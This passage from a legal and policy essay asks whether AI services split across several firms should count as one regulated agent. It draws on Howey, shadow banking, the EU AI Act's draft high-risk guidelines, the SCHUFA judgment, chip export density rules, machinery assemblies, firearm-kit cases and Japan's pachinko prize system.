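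Most of the five firms would be ordinary vendors, since they have no agreement with one another and the owner can replace any of them. The planning service's provider is harder to classify. Its model chooses every action the shop takes, which is close to the SEC's idea of control, but the owner sets the goal and can end the subscription. The friend who wrote the connecting program is also hard to classify. Writing it for this particular shop looks like an informal agreement to help run the system, but posting it online for anyone to use probably would not.

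This approach handles the shop better than *Howey* or the step transaction doctrine because it requires neither a seller of the whole package nor an intention to avoid the law. But it does require someone who arranged the parts or people who acted together. In the market where pricing, forecasting and purchasing services react to one another, nobody arranges or directs the whole, and a customer who merely buys a forecast is not obviously acting in concert with the firm that sells it.

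### Shadow banking, which nobody added up

A bank takes money that its customers can withdraw at any time and lends it out for years. If too many customers want their money at once, the bank cannot call in its mortgages quickly enough to pay them. Governments therefore insure deposits and lend to banks in emergencies, and they supervise banks closely in return.

By 2007, a chain of other firms was doing much the same thing in the United States. Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues (2010), in *Shadow Banking*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compare a bank, which does everything "under one roof", with a chain of specialists that could involve seven steps:

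1. A finance company makes the loans, for example mortgages or car loans.
2. A separate entity called a conduit buys the loans and holds them.
3. A securities firm pools the loans and turns them into tradable securities.
4. Trading desks hold these securities while they await buyers.
5. Securities firms repackage some of the securities into new ones.
6. Investment vehicles and hedge funds buy the results, mostly with borrowed money.
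7. Money market funds and similar investors supply the cash for all this, and savers can withdraw from the funds daily at a steady $1 a share.

The saver at one end had something that looked like a bank deposit, and the borrower at the other had a long-term loan. Poor-quality loans typically passed through seven or more steps, because they needed more repackaging to look safe enough for a money market fund. The liabilities of this system reached nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with around $14 trillion for traditional banks. The $22 trillion does not measure how much the system lent, because it counts some money more than once when the same loan supports securities at several steps.

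Investors in the chain relied on private guarantees instead of deposit insurance. When they began to doubt the guarantors in the summer of 2007, they ran, much as depositors run on a bank. The run peaked after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and ended only after the government replaced the private guarantees with its own. The system shrank by about $5 trillion.

Bank regulation used to depend largely on what kind of institution a firm was, and firms could exploit this. From 1970, the Bank Holding Company Act defined a bank as an institution that both accepted deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. A company could therefore avoid the Act by owning an institution that did only one of the two. The Federal Reserve tried to widen the definition by regulation in 1984, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986)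 that the agency had exceeded its authority. Congress closed most of the gap in the definition the following year, but the change did not cover lending chains with no insured bank at the centre.

None of the links used in the other three areas of law would have connected the firms in this chain. No promoter offered the whole chain to a customer, and no single taxpayer planned its steps. Most firms dealt only with their neighbours in the chain, under contracts to buy, lend or guarantee. Many joined because the arrangement made credit cheaper. Pozsar and colleagues found the boundary with ordinary banking so blurred that they classified the system by its financial instruments rather than its firms. The boundary was blurred partly because banks held many of the securities.

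Better aggregation might not have prevented the crisis. Pozsar and colleagues say the private guarantees failed largely because everyone, including regulators, underestimated how closely the prices of supposedly safe securities would fall together. Officials who had added up the parts could still have judged the whole safe, but they would at least have known how large it was and that it could suffer a run.

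The nearest equivalent for AI is the market of services that nobody directs. The test for that market can't depend on first finding a responsible person, so a regulator would have to measure the activity itself, such as the volume of purchases between automated services that no person approved, and then decide which firms should carry the duties.

Stricter rules on an undivided business can also make dividing it more attractive. According to the New York Fed, *Shadow Banking* predicted that shadow banking would survive the post-crisis reforms, partly because tougher capital and liquidity standards for banks were "likely to increase the returns to shadow banking activity". A strict limit on autonomous agents would similarly increase the reward for splitting an agent across separate services, unless the limit also applied to those services in combination.

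### The complaint that honest businesses cannot know

In *Howey*, Frankfurter made the classic objection to combining separate contracts. He accepted that some people might use separate land and service contracts to evade the law, but saw no sign that Congress had wanted to cover "every innocent transaction" that resembled theirs. After EtherDelta, Venable's *SEC's First Crypto Exchange Enforcement Action Dodges a Key Question* (2018) argued that other platforms could not be certain whether they were running unregistered exchanges. That uncertainty was mainly about which tokens were securities, not about whether to treat the three pieces of software as one exchange. Uncertainty about what is regulated can be at least as troublesome as uncertainty about when to combine its parts, and a law that relied on a vague definition of autonomy would have the same problem.

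The majority in *Howey* said the definition of an investment contract had to be flexible because promoters could devise "countless and variable schemes". Almost sixty years later, the Justice Department's brief in *SEC v. Edwards* made the same argument, quoting an earlier ruling that Congress meant to regulate investments "in whatever form they are made". A precise definition also shows people how to avoid it. In the *Dimension* case, a bank was defined as an institution that took demand deposits and made commercial loans, so owners could avoid the definition by giving up one of those activities.

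I think the reply is convincing for rules that mainly lead to registration or a tax bill, but less convincing for prohibitions. The Howey companies had to register their offering or stop making it, whereas a shop owner under the 24-hour law did not have the option to register and carry on. A flexible test would be fairer if it led first to an order to stop, with heavier penalties for people who carried on.

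Regulators can also reduce the uncertainty by telling certain kinds of firm in advance that they don't expect to act against them. In September 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, did this for companies whose software lets people trade through registered firms. According to *MoFo's Financial Markets & Innovation* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), staff will not recommend action against such a company for failing to register as a broker if it meets certain conditions. It must not hold customers' assets, generate trading signals, or use its own discretion in routing or carrying out orders.

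A similar list for AI would reassure the firms behind the shop's memory, scheduling and checking services, since none of these services chooses what the shop does. The action service would probably qualify too, provided it only carried out instructions. The planning service would not, because its suggestions are equivalent to trading signals. Its maker would need another way to show, for every customer, that it was not helping to run a forbidden agent, even when the customer only wanted help planning a holiday.

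## Does EU law already treat linked AI components as one system?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, contain a rule that comes close to an aggregate-function test. Regulators would treat several linked AI systems as one system if together they influence a sensitive decision about a person. The guidelines interpret the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. An exemption in the Act gives firms a reason to split a system into small parts, and the draft rule would remove that incentive.

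### Classification by purpose

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets no rules for systems with little or no risk. For some systems in between, firms mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Their *providers*, the firms that develop them and put them on the market, must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security.

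A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to certify the product. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

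Purpose here means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The technology matters much less. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may use the same kind of model and call tools in the same way, but the first is high-risk and the second is subject only to transparency duties.

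Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left "agent" out of the Act's legal categories, because a law that defines AI by what it does needs no amendment when engineers change how they build it. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An autonomous agent meets that definition, and so does a planning service that returns one suggestion and stops. The online shop's glue code probably doesn't, because a loop that calls services in a fixed order infers nothing.

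### An exemption that rewards splitting

Under Article 6(3), a provider can keep a system with an Annex III purpose out of the high-risk class if the provider intends it for at least one of four limited tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data or finding duplicates
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
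- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

Such a system does not normally affect the substance of a decision. In the European Commission's example of visa applications, a system that scans each file, converts it to text, puts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify for the exemption. It would not qualify if it also labelled documents as more or less useful, or suggested what the official should do next. A provider also cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

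Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities may check the claim later.

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for a job. A single AI system that read them all and rejected the weakest would clearly be high-risk. Instead, the company buys three services from three firms and connects two of them with a short program.

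| Service | On its own | Under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Converts each CV into a table of fields, such as years of experience | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Part of one high-risk system |
| Finds duplicate and incomplete applications | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Part of the same system if the program drops those applications automatically |
| Finds the employment rules that a manager should read before writing the advertisement | Probably exempt as a preparatory task | Stays outside, because it never affects an individual application |

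The program rejects everyone whose table shows less than five years' experience, which removes 240 people before a manager reads any CVs. That comparison is one line of ordinary code and probably not an AI system. If officials judged each service separately, the company would have rejected most of its applicants without using a high-risk system. But if the first service misread "15 years" as "1.5 years", the program would reject a strong candidate and nobody would notice.

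### How the draft rule joins the parts

In a paragraph on AI systems that form part of a more complex one, the European Commission says they count as a single AI system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If the whole serves an Annex III use, it is high-risk, and its modules lose any exemption they could claim alone. The Commission says split architectures are "assessed as a whole" to prevent providers from avoiding the rules through system design. It applies the same principle to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields also reads the passage as preventing providers from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a system.

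A procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and its outputs do not materially influence the examination of an individual case. The third service in the table stays outside the high-risk system because a manager uses it once to write the advertisement, and nothing it returns affects one applicant more than another.

The company's motive does not affect this classification. An employer who bought three services without having heard of the Act would be in the same position as one who divided a single system to avoid it. Motive matters later, when an authority can impose penalties if it finds that a provider misclassified a system to circumvent the Act. US cash-reporting law similarly has an aggregation rule that applies regardless of motive and a separate offence for splitting transactions to evade reporting.

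Unlike in the financial cases, the draft links the services by their effect on a decision about a particular person. They need not share a seller or be under common control, and the firms need not have acted in concert. Elsewhere in the draft, this effect changes how an airport gate is classified. A gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph only confirms an identity, which is not high-risk. If it also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system. In recruitment, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft treats analysing and filtering applications as one high-risk continuum where the analysis may restrict access to jobs.

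#### What the draft leaves unclear

One passage in the European Commission's discussion of the exemption goes further than the main rule. It denies the exemption to any system that is part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one, without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, the passage could remove the exemption from a harmless tool that sorts school applications merely because an agent calls it. The passage also refers to a paragraph about natural persons when it evidently means the one about complex systems, so the final wording may well differ.

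Timing is a harder problem because providers have to classify a system by the use they intend before they put it on the market. The firm that sells the CV converter cannot know then that a customer will connect it to a program that rejects applicants. The draft refers to a "combined intended purpose" but does not explain whose intention counts when the parts come from firms that have never dealt with each other.

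Another rule in the Act partly answers the question. Anyone who changes the purpose of a system already on the market, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. The company that joined the services would therefore probably become the provider of the combined system. This works reasonably well for a large employer with a legal department, but a small firm might take on an AI developer's duties without realising it.

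General-purpose models raise the question even before they are linked to other components. DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT count as high-risk because a customer could use them for recruitment. The European Commission says this depends on how the provider presents them. If the provider advertises a system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising still promotes them.

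The planner in a split system is usually a general model, so under the draft the part that contributes most to the whole could be high-risk by itself. But a provider that clearly and consistently excludes recruitment avoids that classification, and a customer who uses the model for recruitment anyway becomes responsible instead.

### What force the draft has

The guidelines are not binding, though the European Commission wrote them partly to help the national authorities that enforce the Act decide which systems are high-risk. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It put the draft out for consultation and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have adopted a final version. How the Act applies to agents is also still being worked out. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that members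 of the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice.

The duties that would follow from a high-risk label have not started either. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that the Council approved on 29 June postponed them, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, no authority can show how it would apply the rule on split systems in practice.

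Older systems come under the duties only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date, with an exception for systems that public authorities use. This transitional rule fits a product with one maker better than a split system. If a company replaces one of three linked services with a competitor's, it is unclear whether the design of the whole system has changed.

A provider could also argue that the Commission has stretched the law, since its rule is an interpretation that the article on high-risk classification does not spell out. American regulators lost a similar argument in the *Dimension* case over the definition of a bank. The Commission has a better starting point, because the Act's phrase "machine-based system" does not limit the number of parts or suppliers. The Court of Justice has also read another EU law broadly so that dividing up a decision would not avoid that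 law.

### A score from one firm and a decision by another

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA had provided unfavourable information. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held about them and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only passed on information and that lenders made the decisions.

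The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 did not cover the score, because calculating it was only preparation for the lender's decision. Article 22 might not cover that decision either, if an employee of the lender formally made it.

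In its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The referring German court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating only the lender's refusal as a decision would create a risk of circumvention and a gap in protection. The applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have given one because it did not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

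The Court attached the legal duty to the part that determined the outcome, rather than treating the two firms as one, as the Commission's draft would. The same reasoning would help against a builder who moves the last step of a decision into ordinary code. In the version of the online shop where a service scores ten possible steps and a line of code picks the highest, the code is in the lender's position, and a court following *SCHUFA* could find that the scoring service makes the choice. The court would not need statistics on how often the code follows the scores, because it always does.

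The comparison is weaker on what the maker knows about how its scores are used. SCHUFA produced its scores so that businesses could judge whether people would pay. The maker of a general scoring model may not know that one customer's program acts on every score without human review. Another customer may use the same scores as one opinion among several. *SCHUFA* also interprets the GDPR, not the AI Act, but it is a binding judgment. Similarly, under the draft guidelines, a specific evaluation of a person's case cannot be merely preparatory.

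### Artefacts, conduct and many hands

Better classification may not be enough for agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act regulates separate models and systems, on the assumption that their risks stay much the same after they go on the market. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can all change later without necessarily changing the duties under the Act. If the shop's owner gave the program a larger credit limit and access to the company's payroll, it could do far more damage, but its intended purpose would still be selling lamps.

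Gardhouse and colleagues open with a real case in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, offered steep discounts to people who asked, and lost money over the month. Later models did much better in Anthropic's offices, with a second agent acting as chief executive. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the failure came from the system's behavior throughout its work rather than a single bad output, which a classification made before the system was sold would not have captured.

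They call their other objection the "many-hands problem". The maker of the model understands its abilities but not what a customer will connect it to. The customer understands the business but can't inspect the model. Firms that supply the tools often belong to neither of the Act's main groups of provider, so the law reaches them mainly through contracts. When several agents interact, nobody has all the information needed to judge the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling it in the EU's AI Office, which reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025. The recent amendment helps a little, because a supplier must now cooperate with a customer whose changes make its system high-risk, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out such changes. (How liability should be divided among suppliers is a larger question.)

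Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the Act's functional definition. They argue that it already covers agents, since it mentions varying autonomy, adaptation after release and effects on the physical or virtual environment. They say a provider's first job is to list the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list would look the same for one agent and for five services doing the same work, so splitting would gain nothing, but someone has to be in a position to write it. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the Act. In April 2026, before the draft guidelines appeared, they found no official guidance that dealt specifically with agents.

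For a system that screens job applicants, Nannini and colleagues have the better argument, because applicants lose the job whether the software that rejected them came from one firm or three. The objection from Gardhouse and colleagues is strongest for uses that Annex III does not list. They also consider new laws in California and New York, which place the heavier duties on large developers instead of on particular systems. This avoids classifying each system, but it may miss capable agents from smaller organisations, and the person who connects several services is often a small customer.

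### Purpose is not autonomy

The draft rule does not measure how long a system works or how many steps it chooses for itself. Nannini and colleagues, who classify nine common kinds of agent, find that an agent that runs advertising campaigns and manages sales contacts is subject to transparency and privacy duties but is not on the high-risk list. The online shop's program does similar work, so joining its five services under the draft rule would show only that they form one system that is not high-risk. The results are almost reversed under the imagined law against more than 24 hours of unattended work.

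| Arrangement | High-risk under the Act and the draft? | Over the imagined 24-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent runs the shop for a week | Probably not | Yes |
| Five services and a loop run the shop for a week | Probably not | Only if the law counts them together |
| One service scores a job applicant in ten seconds | Yes | No |
| Two services and a program reject 240 applicants in an hour | Yes | No |

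The shop would become high-risk as soon as it started using AI to judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay later, but only because credit scoring is on the list.

The two laws also differ on human involvement. Under the draft, adding a person does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change the system's purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must arrange human oversight in any case. Under the 24-hour limit, the shop's arrangement would be lawful if a person looked at its plans and approved the next steps once a day.

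Purpose is also easier to identify than autonomy when a system is split across services. However many firms take part in screening job applicants, an official can start with a rejected applicant and trace which services influenced the decision. A week of unattended selling affects many people slightly and doesn't end in a single decision. Drafters who wanted a similar test for combined autonomy would have to give officials a different starting point.

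## What do rules on chips, machinery, firearms and gambling show about combinations of parts?

The European Commission's draft groups AI services by their effect on a decision about one person. Regulators of computer chips, factory machines and guns have had to use other signs that separate parts belong together. At Japan's pachinko halls, by contrast, the connection between the separate businesses is obvious, but the authorities leave them alone.

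### Chips and performance density

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export its most powerful AI chips to China, to keep China from training advanced AI for military use. Because training a large model takes many chips working together, a buyer who couldn't get the best ones could reach the same total computing power with more, weaker chips.

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, in China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, dropped connection speed from the definition and added a measure called performance density, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains. According to the text of the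 new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau wanted to prevent the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal the restricted ones.

The rule uses two formulas:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can theoretically do per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that does 150 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. The die area is in square millimetres and includes only logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower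 the density by adding older, cheaper silicon.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, exporters needed a licence to send upper-tier data-centre chips to China and many other countries. They could send lower-tier chips to China if they notified the bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is under 4,800.

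Suppose a manufacturer splits the design of a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into smaller chips.

| Design | TPP of each chip | Area of each chip | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 4,800 | 800 mm² | 6.0 | Upper tier, because of its TPP |
| Three chips | 1,600 | 267 mm² | 6.0 | Upper tier, because of its density |
| Four chips | 1,200 | 200 mm² | 6.0 | In neither tier |

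Dividing the chip reduces its performance and its area by the same factor, so the density stays at 6.0. A limit on TPP alone would have missed the three smaller chips. The density limit doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600. This floor is easier to defend for hardware than it would be for software, because connecting many small chips is expensive and wastes some of their performance, though the bureau doesn't explain it in these terms.

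This rule still applies to each component separately. Officials classify each chip without knowing how many the buyer wants or what will connect them. A finished computer falls under the AI computer entry only if at least one of its chips reaches the upper-tier limits, however many weaker chips it contains. But licence applicants must add up the TPP of all the chips in each export item, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations.

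Older entries on the same export list cover electronic assemblies that combine processors so that their total performance exceeds a limit, and equipment built to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. These entries are the closest the rules come to restricting glue code, and they are practical because a fast hardware link is a specialised product with a measurable speed.

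Chip designers can also keep a chip just below a published threshold. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the lower tier's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence anyway.

Businesses commenting on the 2022 rule told the bureau that many exporters might be unable to apply its catch-all clause, which covered anything elsewhere on the export list that met the same performance limits. They also pointed out that performance could be calculated in several ways. In 2023, the bureau replaced the catch-all with named entries in nine product categories and specified how to calculate performance. A drafter who starts with a broad clause about combinations of AI services should expect similar pressure to turn it into a list.

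As of late 2026, the density limits appear to remain in force, but officials treat chips above them more leniently. They used to refuse almost every application to send an upper-tier chip to China, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case decisions on Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, if exporters meet certain security requirements. Chips qualify only with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That TPP limit is more than four times the upper-tier threshold. Density still helps determine which chips need a licence, but eligibility for case-by-case review depends on TPP and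 memory bandwidth.

### Machines that work as one

A factory may connect a packaging machine from one company to a labelling machine from another. Each can be safe by itself, but a worker could still catch a hand in the gap between them, where neither company fitted a guard. EU law has dealt with this since 1989 by treating some groups of machines as a single machine with its own safety duties. The Machinery Directive (EUR-Lex, 2019) covers groups of machines that serve one purpose and are set up and controlled to "function as an integral whole".

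The European Commission's guide to the directive gives three conditions, all of which a group of machines must meet to count as an assembly:

- The machines carry out a common function, such as making a particular product.
- The operation of each machine directly affects the others or the whole, so somebody needs to assess the risks of the whole.
- The machines have a common control system.

Connected machines in a row remain separate machines if they function independently. The production lines of a large plant also remain separate, even if one control system runs them all. The guide allows a single line to count as several assemblies if there is no safety-related connection between its sections. DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, similarly counts machines as one assembly only if they work together as a unit in production and also form a unit for safety purposes.

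Whoever joins the machines becomes the manufacturer of the assembly, whether or not they meant to create a new machine. In the packaging example, this would be the factory if its own engineers connected the two machines, or a contractor if the factory hired one to supply the whole line. The manufacturer must assess the risks at the connections, fit any extra guards, keep a technical file, sign a declaration that the assembly meets the safety requirements, and attach the CE mark that shows compliance. The makers of the individual machines remain responsible for their own products and must supply the documents the assembler needs.

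The maker of an attachment can also be responsible for the combination. The guide's example is a support that turns a hand-held woodworking machine into a fixed circular saw bench, a more strictly regulated type of machine. The support's maker must assess the combination and state which machines the support fits, even if another company made the saw. An AI law could similarly put duties on a firm that sells a program designed to connect ordinary services into an agent, as long as the program is sold for use with named services.

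Changes to an assembly are harder to judge. If a factory replaces one machine and the risks stay the same, the rest of the assembly needs no new approval. If the change substantially affects the operation or safety of the whole, officials may treat the result as a new assembly, and every part must then comply. The guide can't give precise criteria for every case and advises people in doubt to ask their national authority. Whether a change creates a new system would often come up with split AI systems, since a customer can replace a service by changing one line in a settings file.

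A regulation due to replace the directive in January 2027 keeps the wording about an integral whole, which suggests that factories and inspectors have found it usable. But inspectors have some advantages over AI regulators. An assembler normally wants a lawful production line and has little reason to disguise it. The law also permits assemblies, so someone who wrongly classifies one as separate machines usually has to do more safety work. Under a ban on autonomous agents, the same mistake could make the whole business illegal.

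The online shop would easily pass the test for an assembly. Its five services have a common function, each service's result affects what the next one does, and the glue code is their common control system. The owner who joined them would be the manufacturer. But the office that sends invoices through translation, data-entry and filing services would pass too, although its program only follows fixed steps. The machinery test can therefore establish that several services form one system, but a law would need another test for whether that system is autonomous. The market of pricing, forecasting and purchasing services would fail the machinery test because it has no common control system.

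### Parts that can become a firearm

A US gun case raised the question of when parts count as the weapon they could form. In the *National Firearms Act*, Congress taxed the making of certain weapons, including rifles with barrels under 16 inches, but not ordinary pistols or longer rifles. Thompson/Center Arms sold a pistol and, for a short time, a kit that could convert it into a rifle with either a long or a short barrel. The government argued that the pistol and kit together were already a short-barrelled rifle. The company paid the $200 tax and sued for a refund.

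The company won *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992) in the Supreme Court, but the justices didn't agree on why. An appeals court had held that nobody "makes" a rifle until someone puts it together. Justice Souter, writing for three of the nine justices, rejected that view because the statute's definition of making also includes "manufacturing" and "otherwise producing", which would be redundant if only final assembly counted. Under Souter's reading, a set of parts counts as a regulated weapon if the parts can only become one. A lawful gun also counts if its owner also has parts whose only use with that gun is to convert it into one.

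The Thompson/Center kit didn't fit either description, since a customer could use it to build the lawful long rifle. Souter found the statute ambiguous about such a kit and applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applied to this tax case because the same definitions carried criminal penalties, even for people who didn't know they were breaking the law. Justices Scalia and Thomas also relied on lenity but found the ambiguity elsewhere, partly in whether the definition covered unassembled parts at all. The other four justices dissented.

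The Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned a different statute, the *Gun Control Act* of 1968, which requires dealers to obtain licences, check buyers' backgrounds and keep sales records, and makers to put serial numbers on their firearms. Some companies sold kits of parts for home assembly without doing any of this, because they thought a kit wasn't a firearm. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022, the federal firearms agency adopted a rule applying the statute to kits that buyers could readily complete. Manufacturers and hobbyists challenged the rule, arguing that the statute covered no kits at all.

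Seven justices upheld the rule, reversing an appeals court that had agreed with the challengers. In the majority opinion, Justice Gorsuch reasoned partly from ordinary language. People name manufactured objects by their intended function, so someone may call an unassembled IKEA flat pack a table. The function of a complete pistol kit sold as "Buy Build Shoot" was equally obvious.

The statute also included a benchmark for how much work could remain. It covers any weapon that a person may "readily" convert to fire, and expressly includes starter guns, the blank-firing pistols used at races. An ordinary person can convert one in less than an hour with common tools, so the majority concluded that the statute must also cover a kit that needs no more time, skill or equipment. The agency's list of factors is similar but adds whether other necessary parts are available.

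The challengers' best argument was that Congress had written "combination of parts" into its definitions of bombs and silencers but not into this one. The majority replied that the omission made this definition narrower than the others but didn't show that it excluded every kit. It conceded that some kits would be too incomplete to count, and compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it's no longer a heap. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court only had to find that it was valid for some kits. It left the harder cases for later, and a seller whose kit needs more work still can't be sure whether it counts.

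These cases suggest two signs that parts belong together: they have no other use, or completing them takes little work. Neither helps much with the shop. Each of its services has many other uses, so the shop resembles the Thompson/Center kit, which included a lawful long barrel. The amount of remaining work is even less useful as a test because AI services are so easy to join. The program took the owner's friend an afternoon, and almost anyone who subscribes to a general model and a service that can act online could build an agent as quickly. A rule based on readiness alone would cover most business users of AI. It would make more sense for a kit from one seller that includes the subscriptions, the connecting program and instructions for running it unattended.

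If the imagined 24-hour law carried criminal penalties and prohibited only "an AI system" from working too long, a court might apply the rule of lenity and decide in the owner's favour if it was unclear whether five separate services counted as one system. Congress avoided much of this doubt for bombs by writing "combination of parts" into the definition, and an AI law could include similar words from the start.

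### Pachinko halls and the booth next door

Pachinko is a Japanese game that resembles pinball and a slot machine. Players rent small steel balls, fire them into a machine, and can win more balls to exchange for prizes. Japan's penal code prohibits most gambling, and the law that regulates amusement businesses forbids pachinko halls from giving cash prizes or buying back the prizes they have given.

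Players still win cash. The hall gives a winner a "special prize", often a small piece of gold in a plastic case, which the player sells for cash at a nearby booth. A wholesaler buys the prizes from the booth and sells them back to the hall, which can give them to other winners. This arrangement, known in Japan as the three-shop system, splits the job of paying winners, which a casino does itself, among three businesses.

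In a written answer to parliament in 2016, the Japanese government acknowledged that some players sold their prizes to third parties. It said that such a purchase wouldn't automatically break the law, but could if the buyer and the hall were in substance the same business. The test therefore depends on whether the buyer and the hall are really separate, regardless of what they do together.

This tolerance has several causes, and it's hard to say how much each one matters. Criminal gangs used to buy prizes from players outside the halls, and police supported independent exchanges partly to push the gangs out. Legal halls are also easier to supervise than illegal ones, because they need permits and their machines must pass tests that limit how much players can win or lose. Players staked around ¥15 trillion a year in the early 2020s, so closing the industry would be costly and unpopular. Critics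 add that former police officials have taken jobs in bodies connected with the industry, which gives the police an interest in keeping it going.

The system has lasted about sixty years and seems to have achieved much of what the police wanted, but it hasn't stopped people from gambling for cash. Officials must have been able to see the connection easily, since players have to walk from one business to the other. Souter's test for gun parts might even have caught the arrangement, because most players have no use for the special prize except to sell it at the booth. The gold inside has some value elsewhere, though, which helps the businesses argue that the prize is genuine.

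Something similar could happen to a ban on autonomous agents if officials preferred split systems from well-supervised firms to agents from unsupervised ones. That policy might be reasonable, but if the systems became capable enough, it would leave the danger that concerns Cohen and colleagues. It would also put people who obeyed the ban at a disadvantage against those who split their agents. Under the Japanese test, the shop would be lawful because five unrelated firms supply its services.

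### Whether software has a similar sign

An official can apply the tests for chips, machines and gun kits without first establishing a motive. For example, the official can calculate a chip's density from its specifications or follow a conveyor from one machine to the next. The table compares these signs with what the shop has.

| Rule | Sign that officials use | Does the shop have an equivalent? |
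|---|---|---|
| Chip density | A measurement that stays the same when someone divides the chip | Possibly, in the planner's ability or the time the work spans |
| Machinery assembly | Common function, effects on one another, common control | Yes, through the glue code |
| Gun parts | No other use, or little work left to do | No other use: no. Little work left: yes, but also true of most customers |
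| Pachinko | Businesses that are in substance the same | No |

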